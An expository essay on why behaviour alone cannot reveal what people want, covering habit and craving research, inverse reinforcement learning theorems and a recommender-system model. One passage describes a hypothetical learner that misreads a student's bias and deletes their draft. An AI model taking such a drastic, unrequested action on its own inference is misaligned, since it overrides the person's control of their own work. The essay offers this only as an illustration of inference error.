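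Zhang and colleagues based this on an experiment with real rats. The rats learned that one sound was followed by a solution three times as salty as seawater, and another by sugar. Cells in the ventral pallidum responded strongly only to the sugar sound. The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats of salt overnight, which had never happened to them before. When the sounds were played again, with nothing to taste, the cells responded to the salt sound at least as strongly as to the sugar sound. Other salt-depleted rats sought out a bitter or sour liquid they had previously tasted mixed with salt.

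A model in which animals only store past values can't explain this, because the rats had no chance to learn that salt had become pleasant. But a lack of salt makes rats like salt as well as pursue it, so the experiment doesn't separate pursuit from enjoyment. In a second experiment, which separates the two better, rats learned that one sound was followed by another and then by sugar. Both amphetamine and the lasting changes caused by earlier doses of it increased the cells' response to the second sound but not to the sugar.

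The full formula predicts this difference between the two sounds, because κ acts only on the reward that comes next:

pull of the cue = κ × next reward + γ × learned value of what comes later

Here γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the first sound has a pull of 0.9 and the second a pull of 1. If κ doubles, the first stays at 0.9 while the second rises to 2. Likewise, a stressful day should increase the pull of an open bag within reach more than that of a bag still in the shop.

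Zhang and colleagues call the model a step towards a better one. They chose values of κ to illustrate the two versions and used whichever version suited each experiment. The results are therefore better evidence for the general idea that a bodily state changes a cue's pull than for either equation. The 84% for the crisps is also an illustration, since nobody has measured κ for a person in that situation.

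### How the devaluation test detects a habit

Incentive salience makes a reward or cue attractive. A habit, as many researchers define it, is a learned link between a situation and a response, which can produce the response even if the person no longer wants the outcome. The standard test for a habit has four steps:

1. **Training:** a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. **Devaluation:** the experimenter lets the rat eat its fill of pellets, or makes it ill after eating them so that it dislikes them.
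3. **Test:** the rat can press the lever again, but no pellets arrive.
4. **Comparison:** the experimenter compares its pressing with that of rats for which the pellets are still worth having.

The third step withholds pellets because a rat that pressed and received an unwanted pellet could learn to stop. Without pellets, the rat can reduce its pressing only if it connects the lever with the pellets and takes account of how little it now wants them. Rats with moderate training do press less. After extensive training they often keep pressing, so researchers conclude that the lever or the cage has come to trigger the response by itself.

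The test works only if the animal knows that the outcome has lost its value. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine gave rats an aversion to sugar water and found that they still searched for it unless they had tasted it again and discovered that they disliked it. Similarly, someone who has not tried a favourite food since an illness may order it because they mistakenly expect to enjoy it, rather than from habit.

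### Stored values and planning

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain the rats' behaviour by two ways of estimating an action's value. One is to store a single number for the action, based on its past results. The other is to plan, which means predicting the action's outcome and judging how good that outcome would be now.

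Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat. With enough training, the stored value of pressing the lever is also close to 1. A rat that plans calculates the same value by predicting that pressing the lever will deliver a pellet, which it can then eat at the food tray. If the rat comes to dislike pellets, their value drops to 0, and so does the value of pressing that the rat calculates by planning. The stored value stays near 1 because it contains no record of what the reward was.

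Using stored values also has an advantage over planning, because it takes less time and fewer mental resources, as Kool et al. (2018) explain, and each step predicted in planning can add an error. Daw and colleagues therefore propose that the brain relies on whichever method gives more certain estimates. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so it should dominate early on. After long training, stored values become reliable and should dominate for actions several steps away from the reward.

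This explains some puzzling results. Going to the food tray, the last step before eating, can remain sensitive to devaluation after the lever press has become a habit. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods also remain sensitive to devaluation after long training. Daw and colleagues suggest that experience spread over more actions and situations leaves the stored values less certain.

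Both methods may also contribute to the same choice. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior* (2014) describes a smoker who decides to quit after a diagnosis of lung disease but struggles at the sight of a cigarette packet. Suppose the stored value of lighting up is 1, its planned value is now −1, and the overall value is a weighted average of the two. If the stored value gets 70% of the weight, the overall value is 0.4 and the smoker will tend to light up. If it gets 30%, the overall value is −0.4 and the smoker will tend not to. In both cases, the smoker has the same goal and can state it accurately.

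*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) reports that about 70% of smokers say they want to quit and fewer than one in ten succeed each year. These figures show a large gap between what people say they want and what they do, but they don't show how much of it is due to habit, since craving and withdrawal could produce the same gap.

### Stale popcorn

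The best-known evidence that people's habits can survive devaluation comes from a cinema. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave filmgoers either fresh or stale popcorn. The Duke Chronicle's *Study claims food choices are habitual* (2011) reports that 98 people took part, that the stale popcorn was a week old, and that participants thought they were answering a survey about what draws people to films. People who did not usually eat popcorn at the cinema ate less of it when it was stale, but those who usually ate it there had as much stale popcorn as fresh, and neither their hunger nor how much they liked the food made much difference.

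When people watched in a meeting room instead of a cinema, a strong popcorn habit no longer predicted that they would eat stale popcorn. In a second study, people ate with their non-dominant hand, and even those with strong habits ate much less stale popcorn than fresh, according to a USC news release. So the habit seems to have depended on both the cinema and the practised movement.

*On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* (2019) offers another explanation for the cinema result, which is that some people may feel a trip to the cinema is incomplete without popcorn and put up with the taste for the sake of the occasion. They would then be pursuing a goal other than eating something nice. The second study counts against this, because popcorn eaten with the other hand should complete the evening just as well. But it doesn't rule the explanation out, since the awkward movement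 may have made people notice how bad the popcorn was. The researchers also could not assign people to have a popcorn habit, so habitual eaters may have differed from the others in other ways.

An observer who had seen only the habitual eaters might conclude that they did not care whether popcorn was fresh. Watching them eat with the other hand would have shown that they did. They knew they were eating, and may well have known that the popcorn was bad, but they could easily have missed the effect of the cinema. David Neal, who led the research, told the newspaper that people think they eat because the food is appetising.

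### Five failed attempts to create habits

If repetition creates habits, longer training should produce them in experiments. A 2009 study of 31 people appeared to show this. People who had pressed keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, whereas people trained for one day pressed less.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to get such an effect, with 304 participants altogether. In the first, people pressed a left or right foot pedal to avoid a shock to the left or right wrist. The experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes in front of them, and checked whether they still pressed the pedal on that side. The second used unpleasant noises. In the third, people earned imaginary coins until a "stock market crash" made some of them worthless. The last two closely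 copied the 2009 study.

The table compares the training in each experiment. The Bayes factor is the probability of the results if longer training does not make people less sensitive to devaluation, divided by their probability if it does. A value below 1 therefore favours an effect.

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
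| Avoid noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| Earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | 4.04 |
| Earn snacks, New York | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average | 3.96 |
| Earn snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average | 3.71 |

The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training, but its most highly trained group was no less sensitive to devaluation than its least trained one. The last three experiments provide moderate evidence against an effect. When the experimenters disconnected the shock electrode, pressing on that side fell by an average of 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points on the other side.

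People still made some responses for worthless outcomes in all five experiments, and many in the two with snacks. These responses could be habit, but they did not increase with practice. They could also have another purpose. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* (2019) notes that people may eat popcorn for its smell, its crunch or something to do, and a full stomach does not remove all these reasons.

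The failures undermine the idea that a few thousand repetitions will reliably make people insensitive to outcomes, but they do not show that people lack habits. The longest training lasted three days, while one diary study found that a new habit takes 66 days on average to form, ranging from 18 to 254. Most of the tasks also gave people a choice of responses, which can prevent habits in rats. And the participants knew they were in an experiment and had little else to attend to, so they could easily override an automatic response.

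More recent methods have had some success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a game that people played on their phones in daily life. Those who trained for longer were less sensitive to devaluation, but the most engaged players, who had more practice and more rewards, were more likely to stay sensitive. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports producing inflexible responses in about an hour. However, the researchers excluded around half of the participants in one experiment and 30% in another, and had not yet tested whether the task predicts habits outside the laboratory.

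It is also uncertain whether people's habits come from stored values. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015), people who planned more in one task were more sensitive to devaluation in another, as Daw and colleagues would predict. But people who relied more on stored values were not less sensitive. In the phone experiment, they were more sensitive, though this result was exploratory. Stored values may therefore describe overtrained rats well but not the person who always buys popcorn.

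### What pursuit and habit leave in a record of behaviour

Both mechanisms can make a person choose something frequently, and they often work together. *The Addict in Us all* (2014) describes someone whose habits keep taking them to places where drugs are available, where they then have to resist temptation. Researchers disagree about how much temptation remains in a long-standing bad habit. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (2025) argues that temptation still matters, whereas the neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins hold that the situation eventually controls the response without any thought of the outcome.

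A fast response may be a sign of habit, because looking up a stored value is quicker than planning. But reward cues also capture attention and draw people towards them, so someone with a strong craving may reach for the reward just as fast. Practice also speeds up actions that people fully intend.

Both mechanisms also depend on cues, but in different ways. A craving can rise and fall with hunger, stress or drugs, and people will find new ways to satisfy it. Someone with an addiction may have to raise money, find a seller and negotiate a price, which no fixed routine could do. A habit is less affected by hunger and more closely tied to one setting and one way of acting, as with the popcorn. A list of purchases would therefore not distinguish a craving from a habit, but a record that included the person's bodily state and how they obtained each item could help.

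Persistence after the outcome has lost its value is the standard sign of a habit, but Robinson and Berridge object that a strong pull could also keep someone going. In several experiments, cues for a food continued to steer people towards it after they had eaten their fill. The formula with κ has trouble explaining this, because κ should fall below 1 after a large helping, unless the cue simply brought that food to mind. Most records of everyday choices would not reveal such persistence. To count another evening of eating crisps as evidence of habit, an observer would have to know that the crisps had gone stale and that the person had tasted them.

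## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a want from an unwanted influence

Cravings, habits and unnoticed cues can all make a person do something more often without making them want it more. An observer can add these influences to the noisy-choice formula but can't estimate their size from behaviour alone, because a stronger want and a stronger unwanted influence change behaviour in the same way.

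### Three people who eat on 70% of evenings

With T at 1, the noisy-choice formula makes the log-odds of eating (the natural logarithm of the odds) equal to the difference in value. Suppose the sight of the open bag also adds a pull:

ln[P(eat) / P(not)] = (v_eat − v_not) + pull

The value difference represents the person's preference. The pull represents anything about the visible bag that makes eating more likely without making the person prefer it, such as a habit or incentive salience. Three quite different people then have the same log-odds:

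| Person | Value of eating minus value of not eating | Pull of the bag | Log-odds | Rate of eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Indifferent eater | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Reluctant eater | −1 | 1.85 | 0.85 | 70% |

Someone who shops for these people should buy crisps for the enthusiast but not for the reluctant eater, and can do either for the indifferent eater.

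The shopper can never learn which person they are dealing with from more evenings of the same kind. They might start out 60% confident that the person is the enthusiast, 30% that the person is indifferent and 10% that the person is reluctant. Each possible record has the same probability under all three hypotheses, so Bayes's rule leaves those figures unchanged after any number of evenings. With ten thousand evenings, the shopper could estimate the sum of value and pull to within about 0.04, but any value would still fit, given a pull that makes up the rest. The 100 evenings seemed to favour a value of 0.85 over indifference by 3,700 to 1 only because the observer had assumed that there was no pull.

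Records from evenings when the bag was in a cupboard might help, but only if the observer assumes that moving the bag changes the pull and not the value.

### Every reward function fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a much more general version of this. They start with a person's policy, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. They suppose that a reward function and a planner together produce this policy. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The learner has to split the policy into the reward function and the planner.

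In the easiest case, the learner is given the person's whole policy, so it can already predict everything the person will do. Even then, every reward function fits the behaviour. For example, a reward function that rewards only eating gravel predicts the person perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces this person's behaviour.

They single out three pairs that explain any policy whatever:

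- **No wants:** the reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always produces the observed behaviour.
- **Perfect rationality:** the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- **Perfect anti-rationality:** the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

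The noisy-choice formula also has a version of the last pair. If T is −1, people tend to choose the option they value less. Someone who values eating crisps 0.85 less than not eating them will then eat them on 70% of evenings, as often as the enthusiast does.

Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward, for example, is harmless because it doesn't change which action is best. Some ambiguities disappear once the learner has watched a rational person in enough different environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that rewards learned in sufficiently varied environments can carry over to new ones even if the learner has not fully identified those rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity is worse because it can remain even when the learner knows the person's complete policy, which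 covers every environment.

The practical consequences could be serious. Regret is the gap between the best result a machine could have achieved for a person and the result it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any course of action, some reward function makes the regret at least half the maximum. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, a learner without further assumptions can't rule out the one that makes its regret this high.

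### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

The planners in these examples are absurd, so a natural reply is that a learner should prefer simpler explanations. Scientists do this all the time when they choose one curve from the infinitely many that fit a set of measurements.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Their argument has four steps:

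1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can work out the policy by applying one to the other. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. The three pairs above come close to that minimum. Given a program for the policy, a few extra lines will define a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, and a few more will define a planner that picks the highest reward.
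3. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Whatever the right explanation is, one with exactly opposite wants is about as simple.
4. The right explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human irrationality in detail.

The last step is a conjecture, supported by examples. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of that effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also need a standard for what counts as a mistake, which is information the policy doesn't contain. People disagree about that standard, both between cultures and within them, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

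These examples make the conjecture plausible, but the argument doesn't need it. Even if the right explanation were as short as any other, its reversal would be just as short, so a learner comparing explanations by length still couldn't tell a person's wants from their exact opposites.

A known weakness of the measure is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character, but they would need to know that explanation first and would only be building it into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising programs that take long to run, and requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but neither helps. A learner could meet the second requirement, for instance, by using the "no wants" pair in half of all situations and the "perfect rationality" pair in the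 other half.

### What background knowledge can and can't do

To infer what someone wants from their behaviour, a learner also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and no amount of observation can supply them. For example, the learner might assume that people usually do things that serve their goals, or that an open bag doesn't make the crisps inside it any better. In probabilistic terms, the learner needs to know how likely each planner is before it can calculate how well a reward function explains the behaviour.

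People make such assumptions constantly, or they could not agree as often as they do about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the need for them with a poker player who calls with a full house, which her opponent can beat only with four tens. She might want the money and think he is unlikely to have them. Or she might want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. The two wants are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If she were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether it estimates the opponent's hand from the cards or from his manner. Even that works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and nobody has labelled the variables in a brain.

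In practice, most people would say they could tell what she wanted by watching her play other hands. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but point out that such an observer is already making many normative assumptions.

A learner that knows some psychology can rule out some of the explanations the theorem allows, such as the gravel-eater and the perfect anti-rationalist, which hardly anyone would defend. It can also use research on cues to estimate how large the pull of a bag of crisps is likely to be. The goal-priming experiments suggested an average effect equivalent to a pull of about 0.63. Suppose, for illustration, that pulls vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the learner has no prior view of how much this person likes crisps. A 70% rate then implies a value difference of about 0.22, give or take 0.5, and a two in three chance that the person prefers eating.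 This conclusion is much more cautious, and more reasonable, than a value difference of 0.85.

But more evenings wouldn't raise the two in three, because all the remaining doubt is about the pull. The research on cues also needed an assumption to draw conclusions about pulls. It found that certain words and objects change what people do, but someone had to decide that the change was an influence on the person and not a change in what they wanted. That decision is easy for a masked word, but much harder for a craving or a habit that the person partly likes.

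So the theorem rules out learning wants from behaviour without assumptions, but not learning them with good ones. The bizarre explanations are not much of a threat in everyday cases. The harder problem is that the enthusiast and the reluctant eater are both ordinary people, so an observer cannot use shared assumptions about human nature to work out which one is on the sofa.

### Learners that allow for temptation

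Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a learner that allows for specific departures from rationality, namely false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. They divide the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is a measure of impatience. With k at 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the same person prefers to wait when both rewards are far off, then changes their mind when the thirtieth day comes.

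Such a person can be naive, expecting to stick to their plan, or sophisticated, knowing that they will be tempted. In the main example, someone walks through a small town with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a doughnut shop. The naive person sets off for the cafe, passes the farther doughnut shop, and goes in. This is odd for someone who simply wanted a doughnut, because the other branch was nearer to where they started. The sophisticated person takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid the shop.

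Some invented numbers show how this happens. Let a doughnut be worth 6 on arrival and −4 one step later, and let the cafe be worth nothing on arrival and 6 one step later. The farther doughnut shop is four steps from the start and the cafe is six. Three steps along, the person is one step from the shop and three from the cafe. With k at 1, the discounted values are:

| | Total without discounting | Seen from the start | Seen from one step away from the shop |
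|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut shop on the way | 2 | 0.53 | 1.67 |
| Vegetarian cafe | 6 | 0.75 | 1.20 |

The person prefers the cafe at the start and the doughnut when it is close. (A nearer branch three steps from the start would be worth 0.70, so they would not go there either.)

The learner uses Bayes's rule to find which of many combinations of values, beliefs, impatience and noise fit routes like these. In one case, a person chose the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once, and the learner gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. The cafe visit counted for more because the person had made the detour to get there, which makes little sense unless they were avoiding temptation. A learner that did not account for temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and attributed the cafe visit to noise.

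Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% said that the person preferred the cafe. This shows that people don't simply assume that someone most values the place they visit most, since nearly everyone would then have said doughnuts. The sample is too small to distinguish 54% from an even split, so the result does not show that people side with the less frequent choice.

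In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice rated temptation as the best explanation of both the naive and the sophisticated routes. Without that history, and without being told that the walker knew the town, people more often offered other explanations, such as that the walker did not know about the nearer doughnut shop, or took the long way round hoping for noodles and found the noodle shop closed. False beliefs therefore also make behaviour ambiguous. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats this problem formally and concludes that behaviour only partly reveals how an agent thinks the world works, which limits how well anyone can predict what the agent will do in new situations.

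It is encouraging that the learner agreed with the participants, but nobody in these stories had real preferences, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than other people's guesses. Their learner also makes the normative assumption that the undiscounted values, 6 for the cafe and 2 for the doughnut, are what the walker prefers. Someone who thinks that choosing the doughnut at arm's length shows the walker's true taste would reject that assumption, and no record of the walker's routes could prove them wrong.

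### Two decision-makers in one person

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, explains temptation by a conflict between two decision-makers with different reward functions. System 1 is fast and automatic, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. System 1 suggests an action, and System 2 can overrule it at a cost in self-control:

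overall value = System 2's reward − ψ × (System 1's reward from its favourite option − System 1's reward from the option chosen)

Here ψ (psi) sets how hard self-control is. In his example, a dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1 assigns the doughnut a value of 1 and the kale 0, while System 2 assigns the doughnut −1 and the kale 1. The doughnut's overall value is −1 and the kale's is 1 − ψ, so the dieter takes the kale only if ψ is at most 2.

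If the dieter orders tomorrow's food today, both systems discount it, but System 1 does so more. Suppose tomorrow's rewards count for 0.6 of their value to System 1 and 0.99 to System 2. The dieter will then order kale whenever ψ is below 3.3. With ψ at 3, they eat a doughnut today and order kale for tomorrow, a pair of choices that no one with stable preferences and ordinary discounting would make.

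This model defines the pull of the crisps more precisely. For a single choice with immediate results, the difference in overall value between the two options is the difference in System 2's reward plus ψ times the difference in System 1's reward. The reluctant eater's System 2 prefers not eating by 1, while System 1 contributes 1.85 towards eating. As before, an observer who sees only such choices learns only the sum.

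Peysakhovich's algorithm uses timing to separate the two systems. A distant doughnut has little effect on System 1, so choices that affect the far future mostly reflect System 2, while choices close to the doughnut reflect both. He tested the algorithm on simulated people walking around a grid with a doughnut and a kale smoothie. Those who started right beside the doughnut ate it, while others walked around it to reach the kale.

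How far the walker stays from the doughnut depends on what System 1 expects. A naive System 1 assumes it will get its way from the next step on, so it keeps expecting the doughnut, and each step away from a nearby doughnut takes self-control. The easiest course is therefore to stay well away. A sophisticated System 1 knows that System 2 will overrule it later, so there is less to resist now, and the walker passes just one step from the doughnut. Peysakhovich thinks the naive version is psychologically more plausible but regards the question as open.

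He then had several algorithms infer the rewards from 50 simulated walks. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes one rational decision-maker, inferred that the walkers liked doughnuts, since that assumption allowed no other explanation for why those who started close by ate them. An assistant that relied on this inference would offer a doughnut to a dieter whose System 2 would rather have nothing. The two-system algorithm, given the correct version of System 1, inferred that only System 1 liked doughnuts.

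An algorithm with the wrong version of System 1 got the order of preferences right when it assumed sophistication and the walkers were naive, but wrong when it assumed naivety and the walkers were sophisticated. A learner that allows for two systems therefore also needs the right account of how they interact.

Peysakhovich says that his method can also test whether a person has two systems, presumably by checking whether the two-system model fits their behaviour better. He doesn't report the result of such a test, which would be useful because his simulated walkers had two systems by design. He also gave the algorithm the exact rate at which each system discounted the future, which would not be available for real people. The method treats System 2's rewards as the person's true goals because he assumes that they are, as he acknowledges.

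### What a wrong choice model costs

A learner could assume the wrong bias as easily as it could wrongly assume that people are rational. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might instead conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

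Shah and colleagues asked whether a learner could work out the bias from data instead. Armstrong and Mindermann's result meant that they still had to make assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to rational or that the learner already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. The second assumption was necessary because a person who always minimises the opposite reward would also plan the same way every time.

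In 2019, Shah and colleagues used a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people who were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Learning the bias gave better results than assuming the wrong one, but the network could only approximate planning, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit. An exact model of a slightly wrong kind of rationality worked better. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners will need to combine data with what researchers already know about human biases. Better networks may since have made learning the bias worthwhile, but they would not remove the need for assumptions.

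No model of human choice is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that, in tasks where actions vary continuously, such as steering, a person's true behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model while the inferred rewards are badly wrong. But the proof relies on a very contrived case, in which the person's behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe.

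Their second theorem excludes such people. Its main condition is, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less likely to choose it over another. Under this condition:

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities

The number c is larger when choices respond more strongly to rewards, and the divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In simulations and in Lunar Lander, a game that real people played, small errors in the model likewise did not cause large errors in the rewards.

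This result is useful for improving models of choice, but it is less reassuring in the case of the crisps. An indifferent person would eat them on 50% of evenings without the pull of the open bag, but eats them on 70% with it. The divergence between those rates is about 0.08. If values can lie between −1 and 1, c is about 0.12, so the formula allows an error of up to about 1.2. The actual error is 0.85. If the bag had raised the rate only from 50% to 52%, the error would have been 0.08. The theorem guarantees a small error only when the influence is small, and an open bag within reach may not be a small influence. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify the true rewards if the learner had the right model, so they set aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

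A badly wrong model often fits the data well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the noisily rational model can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. The learner will therefore always find rewards that explain the person's behaviour, whether or not the person holds them. In the crisps example, a value of 0.85 perfectly fits both the indifferent and the reluctant eater.

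*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers a case similar to an unnoticed cue. In a simulated driving task, the driver has to reach a goal without hitting cones or parked cars, and some of the road is icy. A driver with limited attention may overlook the ice. A standard learner assumes that drivers notice everything, so the researchers let it explain the behaviour by adding a bonus for driving over ice. The learner would then mistake a driver's failure to notice the ice for a preference for driving on it.

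Other errors do little harm. A wrong T only changes the scale of the inferred values, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the same holds for sequences of actions. It also shows that reasonable results are guaranteed when a person behaves like a noisily rational person with slightly different rewards. The indifferent and the reluctant eater both behave like a noisily rational enthusiast, but the reluctant eater's rewards have the opposite sign from the enthusiast's, so the guarantee does not cover the reluctant eater.

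A person's way of choosing may also change while the learner is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods, including those that allow for biases, assume it stays fixed. Someone who discovers a new brand of crisps may eat it for a week to find out whether they like it, and that week's choices would reflect their curiosity more than their taste.

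A bias can even make it easier to infer what someone wants, if the learner knows what the bias is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so a learner can't tell from their path which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that knew about the optimism could learn more from the optimist than from the rational person. In the same way, an observer who knew that the bag had a pull of 1.85 could subtract it from 0.85 and conclude that the person would rather not eat. But the observer can't get the 1.85 from a record of evenings on the sofa.

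### Simulated agents with assigned motives

One recent experiment may seem to contradict this. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters exploring a dungeon. They assigned each character one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good". They then trained neural networks to identify both from what the characters did. The networks identified the motive in 98–100% of cases.

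The task was far easier than inferring what a person wants. Starace and Soule had chosen the motives, so they could show the networks thousands of examples labelled with the right answer. Nobody has such labels for people. Each character also had only one of four known motives, and the dungeon contained objects that set those motives against each other, such as a heavy golden idol that was worth taking for a character who wanted wealth but not for one who wanted safety. The choice on the sofa doesn't separate motives in this way, because hunger, boredom and loneliness all lead a person to reach for the same bag of snacks.

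Starace and Soule kept only games in which the character's actions scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for consistency with its assigned profile. This was a sensible way to check that the language model followed the profile, but it removed many of the cases in which something else guided the behaviour. Those cases make inference from human behaviour hard. A similar filter applied to people would discard the evenings when a reluctant eater gives in and eats.

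The networks did much worse on the moral outlooks, even with the same labels and the same filter. They were right 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Starace and Soule say this is because one action can serve many outlooks. A character might help a stranger out of compassion, out of duty or to gain an ally. When they changed the dungeon so that it tested the characters' values far more often, and let the networks see the questions that characters asked, the accuracy of one type of network rose only from 19% to 23%.

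Even the success with motives depended on which language model played the characters. When Starace and Soule used three other models without retraining the networks, the accuracy for motives fell to around 60%. The networks seem to have learned a choice model of how one language model acts out a wish for wealth, and that choice model was partly wrong for the other three.

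## What happens when systems learn from automatic behaviour

A recommender system constantly acts on its inferences about what people want, using what they have clicked and watched to choose what they see next. If some of that clicking and watching is automatic, the system may give people more and more of something they would rather have less of.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, introduce the problem with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps without thinking. A host who refills the bowl does the guest a favour if the guest loves crisps, but not if the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. They turn this into a mathematical model of an online platform whose operators only want to make users happy. Any harm in the model therefore comes from how the operators interpret behaviour rather than from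 the pursuit of profit.

### A model of watching one more video

In the model, a person sees one item after another, such as videos or posts. System 1 reacts to each item first. If the item appeals to it, the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. System 2 gets to decide only when System 1 is not interested. (Unlike in Peysakhovich's model, it cannot overrule System 1.)

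Four numbers describe the situation:

- **Moreishness (p):** the chance that an item appeals to System 1, so that the person carries on automatically.
- **Span (q):** the chance, after each item, that System 2 still wants more.
- **Value (v):** what an item is worth to System 2 on average while it still wants more. After that, items are worth nothing to it.
- **Outside option (W):** what System 2 would have gained by spending the same time on something else.

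A session has two parts. At first System 2 wants to be there. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Then System 2 has had enough, but the person keeps watching for as long as System 1 keeps responding. This part lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each item costs W, because the person gives up something else and gets nothing for it. Adding the two parts together gives:

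expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means the net benefit to System 2, which Kleinberg and colleagues treat as the person's real interest. If utility would be negative, System 2 foresees this and the person never opens the app, so length and utility are both zero.

Suppose the average item is worth 2 and the outside option is worth 1. The table shows what happens as the content changes.

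| Moreishness (p) | Span (q) | Average session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Just above 5/6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 5/6 | 6 | 6 |

Moving users from the first row to the second makes sessions 20% longer, which an engineer might well call an improvement, even though users lose 20% of their benefit. Moving them from the first row to the last lengthens sessions by the same amount and increases users' benefit by 20%. Average session length is 6 in both cases, so the engineer can't use it to tell better content from content that is harder to stop consuming.

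If the engineers keep making the content more moreish because sessions keep getting longer, they will reach the point where users gain nothing, and the next increase will make users quit. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and suggest that it explains why people who announce they are deleting an account are often the heaviest users. In practice, users would probably leave more gradually than in the table, since people differ in what else they could be doing, and few can calculate exactly what an app is worth to them.

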